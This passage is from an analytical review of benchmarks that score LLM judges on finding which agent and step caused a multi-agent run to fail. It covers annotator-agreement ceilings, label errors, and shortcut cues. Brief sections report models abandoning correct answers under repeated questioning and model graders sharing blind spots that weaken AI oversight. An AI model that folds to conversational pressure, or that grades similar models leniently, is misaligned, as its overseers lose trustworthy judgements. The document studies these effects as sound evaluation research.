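The ceiling is at least A. Each p_j is at most max p and the probabilities add up to 1, so Σ_j p_j² ≤ max p × Σ_j p_j = max p. Another annotator acting as the judge would score A on average, and the best possible judge must do at least as well.

The ceiling also cannot be higher than √A. The square of max p is one of the terms in Σ_j p_j², so max p is at most √(Σ_j p_j²). The average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so the same limit holds over the whole benchmark:

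A ≤ C ≤ √A

In the hotel example, A is 0.46, C is 0.60 and √A is 0.68.

Where the ceiling falls in this range depends on how annotators disagree. If they split evenly between two answers on every run, they agree half the time and the best judge also scores 50%, the bottom of the range. The ceiling is near the top if the same share of annotators choose the most common answer on every run and the rest almost never agree with each other. The range narrows as agreement rises. The 85.8% agreement in *CUADebug* would put the ceiling between 85.8% and 92.6%, while the roughly 52% agreement on TrajErrBench's software-engineering runs would put it between 52% and 72%.

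The calculation uses raw agreement, not kappa, and it relies on several assumptions:

- Annotators answer independently. If they confer first, they may match more often than Σ_j p_j², and A could then be higher than the true ceiling.
- The reference label is one annotator's answer, and that annotator comes from the same pool as the people whose agreement was measured.
- The judge knows the run but not who labelled it or what they answered. A model that had trained on the answer key could score 100%.
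- The runs used to measure agreement resemble the runs used to score judges.

C is also an expected score, so a judge could exceed it by luck on a small benchmark. With many annotators per run, one could estimate C directly from the share who gave the most popular answer, but this estimate is biased when there are only a few annotators.

### Labels that combine several opinions

Many benchmarks choose labels by vote or have an expert settle disagreements, which can raise the ceiling. If three annotators vote on the hotel run and break ties at random, a judge that always names the searcher scores 68% instead of 60%. With 25 annotators, it would score about 95%. Any two annotators still agree only 46% of the time, but a large vote nearly always produces the same winner.

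Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, provide a real example, although they use √A for a different purpose. They assume that every item has one true answer, which nobody has observed, and ask how often the average annotator gives it. Two annotators always agree when both are right. If being right on an item makes other annotators more likely to be right on it too, then both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. The square of the average annotator's accuracy is therefore at most A, and the accuracy itself is at most √A. (This ignores a correction that matters when there are few annotators.)

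They also derive a minimum for the model's accuracy. Suppose that whenever the annotators' combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true answer as to repeat the same mistake. Then the model's true accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the combined labels. If that minimum is above √A, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

To check these assumptions, Xu and colleagues asked ten people to find the most common colour or shape in 100 computer-generated images. They knew the right answers, and both assumptions held. They then turned to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which five annotators judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, √A was 87.9%, and a model called SemBERT matched the annotators' majority vote 91.9% of the time, so they concluded with high confidence that the model was more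 accurate than the average annotator. No model could expect to match a single annotator more than about 87.9% of the time. SemBERT could score higher only because the majority vote combined several opinions.

I would hesitate to apply this certification to failure attribution, because any mistakes that judges and annotators share would count as correct answers. The certification also requires one true answer per run, which the hotel run doesn't have.

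Expert adjudication is harder to analyse than a vote. If the expert finds evidence that settles the question, other careful readers could find it too, and the ceiling for that run rises towards 100%. If the expert picks one of two equally defensible steps, another expert might pick the other, and the ceiling stays near 50% even though the run's label looks as certain as the others. A second expert would have to adjudicate some of the same runs independently to show which case is more common. A model can also score above the annotators' agreement with the adjudicator. Boguslav and Cohen mention a 2015 competition on clinical records in which a few systems did.

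### The ceiling on LongRCA

For *LongRCA Bench*, the 40.3% agreement on steps gives a √A of 0.635, so the ceiling for labels from a single annotator is between 40.3% and 63.5%. The best method that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested on the full benchmark was their own, which scored 24.1%. It retrieves suspicious steps from the log and then checks whether earlier instructions already contained the error.

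The fairest comparison uses the 294 runs with several annotations. The method averaged 23.5% against randomly chosen annotators' labels, while another annotator would have scored about 40%, so ambiguity alone does not explain the method's low score.

Disagreement may still account for most of the 76.5 points between a score of 23.5% and a perfect score. If the ceiling is 40.3%, disagreement accounts for 59.7 of those points and the method's own failings for only about 17. If the ceiling is 63.5%, disagreement accounts for 36.5 points and the method's failings for 40. These figures count all disagreement, whether it comes from real ambiguity or from annotators' careless mistakes.

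Allowing near misses doesn't close the gap. Annotators were within five steps of each other in 50.3% of pairs, while the method came within five steps of a random annotator 36.2% of the time. (The lower limit on the ceiling still holds with this looser scoring, but the upper limit of √A does not.)

Changing the underlying model helped only a little. On a 200-run subset, the same method scored between 27.0% and 31.5% with four different models and 13.5% with a smaller one. The four stronger models therefore had similar scores, all below the lowest ceiling consistent with the agreement figure. However, the subset takes 40 runs from each of the benchmark's five sources, so its mix differs from that of the runs with several annotations.

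This difference matters more for roles. Annotators agreed on the role in 66.1% of pairs, which implies a ceiling between 66.1% and 81.3%. The method scored 51.1% on the full benchmark, well below that range, but with GPT-5.6 Sol it scored 64.5% on the subset, almost the same as human agreement. Part of the rise comes from the subset's easier mix of runs. Always naming each source's most common role would score about 54% if the five sources counted equally, compared with 40.3% on the full benchmark.

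The method is also inconsistent. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues applied it three times to the same 30 runs, any two attempts named the same step in 50.0% to 56.7% of them. The inequality applies to the method's repeated answers as it does to the annotators'. If two attempts agree half the time, the method's expected agreement with any fixed set of labels is at most 71%. Inconsistency could be lowering the method's score, but that limit is far above its actual score.

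The main weakness in this calculation is that the 294 runs, about a quarter of the benchmark, may not be typical. With 310 pairs, the margin of error on 40.3% is also roughly five or six points either way. Agreement was much lower in the practice stage, at 24.7%, which would allow a ceiling barely above the best score. I would put more weight on the later figure because the annotators in the practice stage were still learning to navigate long logs. Even if the 294 runs are not typical, agreement on the remaining runs would have to be about 18% or less, lower than in the practice stage, to bring the ceiling for the whole benchmark down to 24.1%.

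It is also unclear how much adjudication raised the ceiling. Most labels began as one annotator's answer, so the experts had no disagreement to settle. On the 294 runs, all six methods scored slightly lower against the final labels than against those of a randomly chosen annotator. If the experts had mostly chosen the most common answer, a good method should score higher against the final labels. But these methods may be too weak to benefit, and the differences were under two points.

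### Measured ceilings and inferred ones

A ceiling is more convincing when the evidence for it comes from the labels and not from the scores it is supposed to explain. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates a ceiling this way for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. The researchers collected several people's labels for every test image and used them to estimate the lowest error any predictor could reach when sorting the images into two groups, which was 3.48%. A standard image classifier came close to that limit, with an error of 3.85% against labels sampled from the same people.

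In Santhoshkumar (2026), *TamilEOT*, a similar check led to the opposite conclusion. The dataset contains 18,485 clips from Tamil phone calls, and the task is to tell from the sound alone whether a speaker has finished. Santhoshkumar first labelled the clips by rule, treating any pause inside a transcript segment as unfinished speech. A listener who heard 197 clips without seeing the labels agreed with only 44.4% of the "unfinished" labels in the sample. The rule roughly tracked whether the speaker meant to continue, while the listener judged whether the sentence was complete. These criteria give different labels when a speaker finishes one sentence and then starts another. Annotators can likewise label the same failed run differently when they define the responsible step differently.

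Santhoshkumar then relabelled the data with a language model that can process audio, and estimated from the same 197 clips that 97.1% of the new labels were right. The best detector scored 86.13% on the test set, so Santhoshkumar concluded that label quality was not limiting it. The estimate is rough because it depends on one listener and doesn't measure how often other listeners would disagree. But two other results support the conclusion. Several other language models matched the listener on more than 90% of the clips, so much higher scores seem possible. A larger version of the detector also beat the smaller one by 2.4 points, more than the 0.87-point difference among three identical training runs.

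Anderson (2026), in *Certainty-Validity*, instead infers a ceiling from a plateau. Anderson's neural network has units that must commit to a positive value, a negative value or zero, and it tends to stop at about 83% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, handwritten characters and IMDB film reviews. Anderson attributes this to the data, proposing that 83% of the examples are clear and 17% ambiguous:

accuracy = clear share × 100% + ambiguous share × chance

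Anderson puts chance accuracy at roughly 40% for a two-way choice, although random guessing between two equally common answers would be right half the time. Even with 40%, the formula gives 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.40 = 0.898, or about 90%. For the formula to give 83%, about 28% of the examples would have to be ambiguous. The 17% figure also has no independent support, because it is the share of examples the network got wrong. By the same reasoning, a plateau at 60% would mean that 40% of the data was ambiguous.

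As separate evidence, Anderson reports that accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose from 83% to 97% after shirts, pullovers and coats, which look alike, were removed. But removing the hardest classes makes almost any test easier, so accuracy would rise whether those images are truly ambiguous or the network is just bad at telling them apart.

Anderson also proposes a way to distinguish the two explanations. Mistakes should be mostly confident if the network is the problem and mostly uncertain if the data are ambiguous. On film reviews with strong opinions, 58% of the mistakes were uncertain after one pass through the training data. That share fell to 42% after the second pass, when accuracy was 82.7%, and to 26% when accuracy peaked at 87.0%. Anderson interprets the fall as overfitting, but by the proposed test the later results suggest that the network is the problem. These reviews also excluded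 the mixed opinions that were supposed to cause the ceiling.

Anderson's own networks reached 85.56% on the full set of reviews, so the plateau is not a ceiling even for them. Anderson acknowledges that conventional networks can exceed 83%, but says they do so by memorising texture or statistical noise. Memorising the training images would not by itself help a network label new ones. If texture does help it label clothes it has never seen, the pictures contain the information needed to tell those clothes apart, and Anderson's network is failing to use it.

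## What has moved the scores so far?

Judges score much higher on Who&When now than they did in 2025, against the same labels. Each gain followed a particular change, such as a clearer prompt, a fuller log or a newer model, so it helps show what had limited the scores. If a new prompt triples a judge's score, the labels cannot have been what limited the old score. But a higher score does not always mean better diagnosis, because on some benchmarks, rules that never examine how a run went wrong do as well as capable models, or better.

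### Numbered steps and restated guidance

Ma and colleagues got one of the largest gains by numbering the steps in the log. They started from the original prompt, which gives the judge the whole log at once, and included the correct answer to the task. With that prompt, GPT-4o named a step past the end of the log in 13.8% of the Magentic-One runs and 20.6% of the CaptainAgent runs, apparently because it had to count the messages itself.

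One version put a number in front of every step. A further version also added a short reminder of the guideline the Who&When annotators followed. The table gives average accuracy over three attempts.

| Judge and prompt | Magentic-One, agent | Magentic-One, step | CaptainAgent, agent | CaptainAgent, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original prompt | 55.2% | 6.0% | 55.2% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o, numbered steps | 52.3% | 20.7% | 58.7% | 40.5% |
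| GPT-4o, numbered steps and guideline | 59.2% | 23.6% | 57.4% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5, numbered steps and guideline | 59.2% | 23.6% | 62.4% | 45.8% |

Numbering the steps in the logs accounted for most of the improvement. On the Magentic-One runs, it more than tripled GPT-4o's step accuracy, but the model blamed the right agent about as often as before. At least part of the gain came from GPT-4o no longer having to count steps. Other models that read the same unnumbered logs also had to count, so some of the 2025 plateau was probably unrelated to ambiguous labels or poor reasoning about errors.

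The reminder helped much less. It raised the score on the Magentic-One runs by about three points, which amounts to fewer than two of the 58 runs and is within the variation between attempts. On the CaptainAgent runs, it lowered the score by five points.

The guideline may also conflict with the benchmark's formal definition. Under the guideline, annotators choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, then the first step at which that agent went wrong. Under the definition, they would look only for the earliest decisive error. If a reader of the hotel run considers the planner's vague instruction a small mistake and the searcher's false total a serious one, they would blame the searcher under the guideline but the planner under the definition.

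Instructions matter even more when a label depends on a convention that a judge could not guess. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents, which often fail by giving up and handing the customer to a human. If no earlier action had made the goal unreachable, Naagarajan and Streif labeled the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step. As a judge, Mistral-Small-24B, an open model, matched the label in 41% of one set of 34 airline runs and 5% of another set of 39. After being told the convention, it matched 85% and 31%, and no run went from right to wrong. On the first set, most of its original misses came from using a different criterion for a decisive step.

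### Runs with doubtful labels

Ma and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on the 29 runs whose labels they rechecked. The last column below averages the scores for the 14 uncertain runs and the 15 clear ones, weighted by the number of runs. For GPT-5, this is (14 × 7 + 15 × 53) / 29 = 31.

| Judge | 14 uncertain runs | 15 clear runs | All 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 44% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 53% | 31% |

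The older model looks slightly better over all 29 runs, but GPT-5 leads by nine points on the clear ones. If a benchmark published only the combined score, performance would seem to have plateaued.

Doubtful labels still explain only about a third of what GPT-5 missed. If it had done as well on the uncertain runs as on the clear ones, its combined score would have been 53% instead of 31%, recovering 22 of the 69 points it lost. The other 47 points reflect its failure rate on runs whose labels the reviewers trusted.

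The sample is too small to rank the two models. Each model read every run three times, so the percentages on the 15 clear runs correspond to 24 correct answers out of 45 for GPT-5 and 20 for GPT-4o. That four-answer difference could easily be luck, but GPT-5's drop on the uncertain runs is less likely to be. Counting runs rather than individual answers, GPT-5 matched the label on about one of the 14 uncertain runs and eight of the 15 clear ones. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 70 times.

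That calculation assumes that the sorting did not depend on the models' answers, which is open to question. Ma and colleagues call their review independent, but they present it as a follow-up to comparing those answers with the labels, and they do not say whether the reviewers worked without them. A reviewer who knows that GPT-5 chose a different step may look harder for reasons to doubt the label. This alone could produce a gap between the groups, even if the labels were equally good in both. (One sentence in their appendix has the result backwards, with better agreement on the uncertain runs, but it conflicts with their own percentages.)

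Their published notes give reasons that anyone can check against the logs. In one uncertain run, the label marks step 4, but they found no obvious error there. Between steps 14 and 20, the coordinating agent told a file-reading agent to open a PDF that the browsing agent may not have downloaded, and the file-reading agent could not find it. At step 23, the model provider's content filter ended the run. Someone who has never seen the models' answers could use logs like this one to repeat the sorting.

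The two groups also differ in difficulty. Eleven of the 14 uncertain runs contained at least two attempts at the task, and those eleven logs were 51 to 130 steps long. Judges tend to do worse on long logs whether or not the label is sound. In five of the 15 clear runs, the label marks a step where a content filter stopped the model, which is hard to overlook.

Even those five labels are open to dispute. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, content-filter crashes ended 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The label still has to name an agent, although it is debatable whether any agent is responsible for such a crash.

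### Fuller records

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues let the judge, GPT-4o, inspect any step of the 220 failed runs in TraceElephant. They then removed parts of the record.

| What the judge could read | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Removing the agents' inputs lowered step accuracy by 11 points, and also removing the system description lowered it by only two more. Missing context therefore accounts for a drop of about 13 points on this benchmark.

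Supplying the missing inputs might not help as much on Who&When. The TraceElephant annotators had the full record, so a judge without it had to match labels based on evidence it couldn't see. The Who&When annotators, however, read the same incomplete logs as the judges. Where those logs leave out something essential, both had to guess, so the labels are doubtful and a judge with the full record might correctly disagree with them.

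Nor can it explain most of the missing points. If the share of Who&When failures that the logs leave unclear is close to Chen and colleagues' minimum of 21%, a judge that missed all of them and got every other run right would still score 79%. (They do not describe how they counted these cases.)

Letting the judge test its guesses raised step accuracy slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs. The judge proposed up to three candidate steps, corrected each one in a rerun, and checked whether the next three steps improved. Its accuracy is probably still far below the ceiling, which is just under two thirds or higher if the annotators' alpha used the 0-or-1 distance.

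On TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, the judge also missed early mistakes more often than late ones. It found 52% of the labelled steps in the last third of the log, 19% in the middle third and 8% in the first third. An early mistake, such as a poor plan, often has no visible effect until much later. This looks like a weakness in the judge, although people may also find it harder to agree on early mistakes.

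### Newer models and methods

The best scores on Who&When come from newer models and from methods built for the task. Naagarajan and Streif compiled the published results of several such methods: AgenTracer-8B, CORRECT, RAFFLES and CHIEF. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), Raj, Lee and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the CaptainAgent runs. The table compares these models' step accuracies with the earlier ones. Its first row shows the best score from a rule that names the same position in every run.

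| Method | 126 CaptainAgent runs | 58 Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 15.9% (first step) | 12.1% (last step) |
| Best result in the original 2025 paper | about 25% | about 9% |
| GPT-4o, numbered steps | 40.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5, numbered steps and guideline | 45.8% | 23.6% |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | 17.2% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 42.9% | 20.7% |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | 27.6% |
| CHIEF | | 29.3% |
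| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.3% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.6% | |

AgenTracer-8B is the most informative of the specialised methods because it is small. Zhang and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter model on failed runs that they replayed with corrections to find the step that mattered, and on runs into which they deliberately put errors. On Who&When it beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18.18%. The logs evidently contain information that the larger models did not extract. Because the training labels did not come from the Who&When annotators, AgenTracer-8B is also less likely than a probe trained directly on their labels to have learned those annotators' personal habits.

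Other researchers have had trouble checking this result. Chen and colleagues tried to rebuild AgenTracer and three other methods, none of which had runnable code available, but could not match the reported accuracy. Naagarajan and Streif could not rerun the specialist models because the weights were not public.

Besides the method, the rows of the table also differ in the prompt and in whether the model was given the correct answer to the task. AgenTracer-8B scored 42.9% on the CaptainAgent runs with the answer and 37.3% without it, a difference of seven runs. The prompt matters at least as much. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored higher with numbered steps than Claude Opus 4.8 did two years later with a different prompt. A single score therefore reveals little about a model, and this comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o is better at diagnosis.

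The top scores on the CaptainAgent runs now cluster again. RAFFLES and GPT-5.5 each matched 65 of the 126 labels (52%), and the best commercial model that Zheng and colleagues tested also reached about 52%. This may be a new plateau, but it is probably below the ceiling. The Who&When annotators initially disagreed about 20% of the time. If that figure applies to steps, and to these runs, the ceiling for matching one annotator's labels is between 80% and 89%.

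Raj and colleagues tested whether judges stop reading too soon. Their method, Continual Search, prompts a judge three more times after it answers to challenge its answer and look for evidence it has not examined. As a control, they asked the same judge to reconsider without searching further. On TRAIL, whose median log has about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Claude Opus 4.8's weighted F1 rose from 0.482 to 0.543 with searching, and only to 0.488 with reconsideration. Taking a majority vote over four separate answers lowered the score to 0.430 and cost nearly twice as much as Continual Search. The gain from searching therefore came from reading more of the log rather than from extra computation alone.

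On MegaRCA-Mix, a set of 50 very long runs that Raj and colleagues assembled, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.356 to 0.569 under both conditions, so searching does not always explain the improvement.

Continual Search lowered scores on Who&When. GPT-5.5 fell from 51.6% to 43.7% with it, a loss of ten runs, while plain reconsideration lowered the score only to 49.2%. The median CaptainAgent log has only 2,400 tokens, so the judge had usually read everything before its first answer. Unread evidence therefore cannot explain the low scores on these short logs.

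Raj and colleagues attribute the drop to conversational pressure, since models often abandon a correct answer when someone keeps questioning it. Ambiguous labels could also contribute, because when two steps are defensible, a judge that has to challenge its first choice may move to the other one. Ambiguity would be the more likely cause if people also disagreed on most of the ten lost runs.

### High scores from surface cues

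One way to avoid doubtful labels is to create the errors deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run exactly up to some step, introduces an error there and lets the run continue. It contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. Each run's label is the step where the error was introduced, so annotators don't have to vote on it.

Xu and Gao found that a judge may be able to locate these errors without diagnosing them. Two of the benchmark's text-based systems, ALFAgent and smolagents, record the agent's reasoning at each step. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier to score each step separately, based on its words and word pairs, and took the highest-scoring step as the answer. Using only the reasoning, the classifier found the error in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95.2% of the 3,276 smolagents runs. GPT-4.1, given the whole log, found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors.

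This classifier cannot compare one step with another, which real diagnosis often requires. In one ALFAgent run, the agent decides that a book "has been accounted for" and goes to put it on the sofa. Only the earlier steps show that it never found the book. The classifier still picked the right step. The words it weighted most heavily included "already", "so" and "now", which are common when an agent wrongly assumes it has made progress.

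Some faulty steps may show the mistake so plainly that a careful reader could find it from the step alone. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests cannot distinguish this from traces left when the benchmark's makers inserted the errors. In either case, a near-perfect score on these runs is not evidence that a judge checked the step against the rest of the log.

ALFAgent has another cue that is clearly an accident of how the benchmark was built. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's reasoning fields are empty after the inserted error, so the last step with any reasoning is the correct answer. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small Qwen models on the benchmark's labels, twice each. All four judges scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1.

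Xu and Gao then filled the empty fields with ordinary reasoning about the task and left the error where it was. The two judges with 1.5 billion parameters lost 98 and 99 points, and the two with eight billion lost 31 and 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on these labels, lost four and nine. The word classifier, which cannot detect where the reasoning stops, also lost nine points, so the added text made the task slightly harder. The rest of the fine-tuned judges' losses must come from their dependence on the cue.

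Cues like these can also decide which method ranks first. On AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a one-turn word classifier tied at 50.3%. About two thirds of the failures in that test contain inserted errors, and the rest occurred naturally. The classifier was right on 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% and 54.5%. The tie therefore depended on the mixture, and GPT-4.1 would have scored higher than the classifier if more of the failures had been natural. Part of the difference between inserted and natural errors may come from the subject matter, since every coding failure in the test has an inserted error.

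Plain label errors lowered the scores on Aegis, a third benchmark. Models must name the agents at fault in a conversation, but 417 names in the answer key matched no agent in the relevant conversation. Of these, 275 differed from an agent's name only in capitalisation or surrounding spaces. After Xu and Gao standardised the names, GPT-4.1's micro-F1, which gives partial credit for a partly correct list, rose from 50.0% to 67.3%.

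Even this 17-point gain is weak evidence of diagnostic ability, because the same correction raised the score of a rule that blames every agent from 49.2% to 62.9%. GPT-4.1 is much more clearly ahead of the rule when an answer has to name exactly the right set of agents, scoring 23.0% against the rule's 3.5%.

### Rules that use only the step's position

An even simpler method, always blaming the step in the same position, can also score high. Naagarajan and Streif's rule, which always picks the last step, scored 67% to 96% on three sets of customer-service runs. GPT-4o tended to pick an earlier cause and scored lower on all three.

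The rule works because replay confirmed that an action put the goal out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures. The rest have the give-up label, which is nearly always at or near the end. On failures with a confirmed step, the rule did little better than guessing. The high scores therefore come from the labelling convention and would not hold for runs that fail because of a harmful action in the middle.

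*Who&When Pro* has a milder version of the same problem. Xu and Gao tested a rule that picks either the last step or the one before it, whichever works better for each system. The rule was right on 51.4% of the 6,257 text runs, and on 78.8% of those from one mathematics system.

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how far a method exceeds the best rule of this kind:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best fixed-position rule

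The candidates are the first, middle and last steps, and the best one should be chosen using a separate half of the runs so that chance does not inflate its score. A method that only exploits position gets an L of about zero.

On the CaptainAgent runs in Who&When, RAFFLES has an L of 35.7 points and AgenTracer-8B has 27.0. The best result in the original paper has an L of 9.5, with a 95% interval from −1 to 19, so it may have been no better than always naming the first step. On the Magentic-One runs, that paper's best result scored below always naming the last step. The 2025 plateau was close to what a judge could score without reading anything, and position does not explain most of the later rise on the CaptainAgent runs.

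A positive L does not rule out other cues, such as the wording of the faulty step. Xu and Gao did not run their tests on the original Who&When. It may have fewer of these cues, because its failures occurred naturally and the word classifier did poorly on natural failures in AFTraj. The one-step classifier is still worth running on these logs, since the test needs no new labels.

### Repairing the run

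A diagnosis that helps repair a system is useful even if it doesn't match a label. Zhang and colleagues fed AgenTracer-8B's diagnoses back to existing multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT and MaAS, and reported performance gains of 4.8% to 14.2%.

Ma and colleagues mainly measured whether failed runs could be repaired. Their method, DoVer, divides a failed run into its separate attempts at the task and proposes a faulty step in each. It then rewrites the coordinating agent's plan or instruction at that step and restarts the run from there three times. On tasks from Who&When, 17.6% of the restarted runs succeeded, compared with 27.5% on a set of easier GAIA tasks and 49.0% on mathematics problems with a different multi-agent system. Two simpler methods, which gave the system feedback only after its final answer, repaired none of 26 failed runs.

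Some of the restarted runs would have succeeded without a good diagnosis. When Ma and colleagues reran 57 of the Who&When tasks from scratch to collect new failures, five succeeded without any correction. It is therefore fairer to compare the 17.6% with about 9% than with zero. The model that wrote the corrections also had the right answer to the task, so a correction could have contained a hint.

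Of 99 repair attempts on the GAIA tasks from Who&When, 57 did not settle whether the diagnosis was right, often because the agents did not or could not carry out the new instruction. Another 16 confirmed the diagnosis, because at least two of the three restarted runs succeeded, and five partly supported it. The remaining 21 counted against it, because the agents followed the correction and made little or no progress.

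Three of the inconclusive tasks became solvable after Ma and colleagues let the browsing agent jump to the bottom of a page and improved its handling of PDFs. For two of those tasks, their earlier review had found no clear error at the step that Who&When labels as decisive. A developer who checked those steps would have found little to fix, because the agents needed a better tool.

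## Do errors that models share point to bad labels?

Two judges with the same score may fail on the same runs or on different ones. If they fail on the same runs, wrong labels are an obvious possible explanation, because a judge that finds the right step is marked wrong when the label is wrong. But judges trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by measuring how much models' errors overlap, examining their wrong answers, and rechecking the cases they failed.

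### Measuring shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa to whether two models were right or wrong on each case, whatever their answers were. If the models' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and they fail independently, the share of cases on which they are both right or both wrong should be

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

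Putting c_exp and the observed share, c_obs, into the formula for kappa in place of P_e and P_o gives the error consistency.

Suppose two judges each match the label on 70 of 100 runs, and there are 24 runs that both miss. If they failed independently, they would both miss only about 9 (0.3 × 0.3 × 100). Each judge misses six runs that the other gets right, and both are right on the remaining 64. They are both right or both wrong on 64 + 24 = 88 runs, so c_obs is 0.88, while c_exp is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Error consistency is therefore (0.88 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.71.

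The tie Xu and Gao found on AFTraj between GPT-4.1 and a one-turn word classifier looks very different. The two failed together slightly less often than chance would predict, so their error consistency is about −0.13.

High error consistency is harder to interpret, because some runs are harder than others. Suppose both judges always get 60 easy runs right, and each independently has a 75% chance of failing on each of the 40 hard ones. Each would still score 70 on average, and they would miss about 22 or 23 of the same runs. Error consistency would be about 0.64, so most of the 0.71 in the example could come from differences in difficulty rather than bad labels or shared quirks.

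Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with image-recognition networks. On line drawings of things like cars, dogs and chairs, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's errors were. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero. The drawings were traced from photographs, which leaves little room for dispute about what they show, so the networks probably shared a weakness. A similar comparison would be useful in failure attribution. Researchers could score a new annotator against the reference labels, just as they score the models, and see whether the annotator misses the same runs.

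Error consistency also ignores which wrong answers the models gave. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that takes this into account. If each model gives a single answer, c_obs becomes the share of cases on which the two answers are identical. For questions with m options, chance agreement becomes

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

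because two independent wrong answers would coincide only once in m − 1 times. (The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option.)

Suppose each of the 100 runs has ten steps. If the two judges name the same wrong step in 20 of their 24 joint failures, CAPA is 0.68. If they do so in only 4, it is 0.36. Error consistency is 0.71 in both cases. CAPA still assumes that independent mistakes are spread evenly over all the wrong steps, although most steps in a real log are clearly not the error. Two judges who guessed independently between the same two suspicious steps would agree half the time, and CAPA would overstate their similarity.

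### What each explanation predicts

Runs where several judges all miss the label are the most informative, because the two explanations make different predictions about the judges' answers and about what new annotators would say.

| Explanation | Judges' answers | Fresh annotators' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Label error | Strong judges agree on one other step | The same step as the strong judges |
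| Label ambiguity | Spread over a few defensible steps | Spread over the same steps |
| Shared weakness | Scattered, or all on one tempting wrong step | The labelled step |

When every judge picks the same step and the label marks a different one, the label may be wrong or the judges may share a weakness. Someone has to read the log to tell which, because the judges' answers can look the same in both cases.

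*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it tested missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On one of those questions, every model chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 of the 37 did. If the models had picked at random among nine wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of them. These seven questions are a sensible place to start looking for errors in the answer key, but the agreement could equally come from a popular misconception.

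### Why a vote among models cannot replace the answer key

Models often make the same mistakes, so a label isn't necessarily wrong when strong models agree on a different answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had chosen wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

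Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. After they accounted for company and design, more accurate models still had more errors in common. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. They warn that models used to check other models may increasingly have the same blind spots as the models they check.

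Bad labels could produce part of this trend. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 30 of them with the wrong answer in the key, and two models each know the right answer to 95% of the questions. If their real mistakes are independent, both models will be wrong on only two or three of the correctly labelled questions. They will both give the right answer on about 27 of the mislabelled ones, and the benchmark will count this as the same error. Two models that know only 60% of the answers would both be wrong on about 155 correctly labelled questions, far more than the 11 or so mislabelled ones they would both answer correctly. As models improve, label errors therefore make up more of the mistakes they appear to share. This explanation works much less well for weaker models, since most of their errors are real.

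When models share errors, a majority vote among them can produce wrong labels. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote failed to pick a right answer that some model had given. If the benchmark had used the vote as its answer key, nearly 16% of the labels would have been wrong (assuming the existing key is right).

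Those errors would also have distorted the ranking of models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, less accurate models scored too high because they got credit for repeating that model's mistakes. More accurate models lost points where they were right and the key was wrong. Goel and colleagues had models grade free-text answers without a key and found a similar bias towards models that resembled the grader. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

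Agreement among models is still useful for deciding which labels to check. Confident learning, a statistical method for finding label errors, uses models' predictions in a similar way. The reviewer then needs evidence that doesn't come from the same models, such as the full log or a rerun.

### Can confident disagreement rule out ambiguity?

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, argues that one can tell ambiguity from model failure by how the models disagree. Rhodes asked four models whether simple code could check a condition or whether it needed judgement. For example, code can check that a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but not that a disclosure is adequate. On clear cases, pairs of models agreed almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance from the US financial regulator FINRA, the kappas fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

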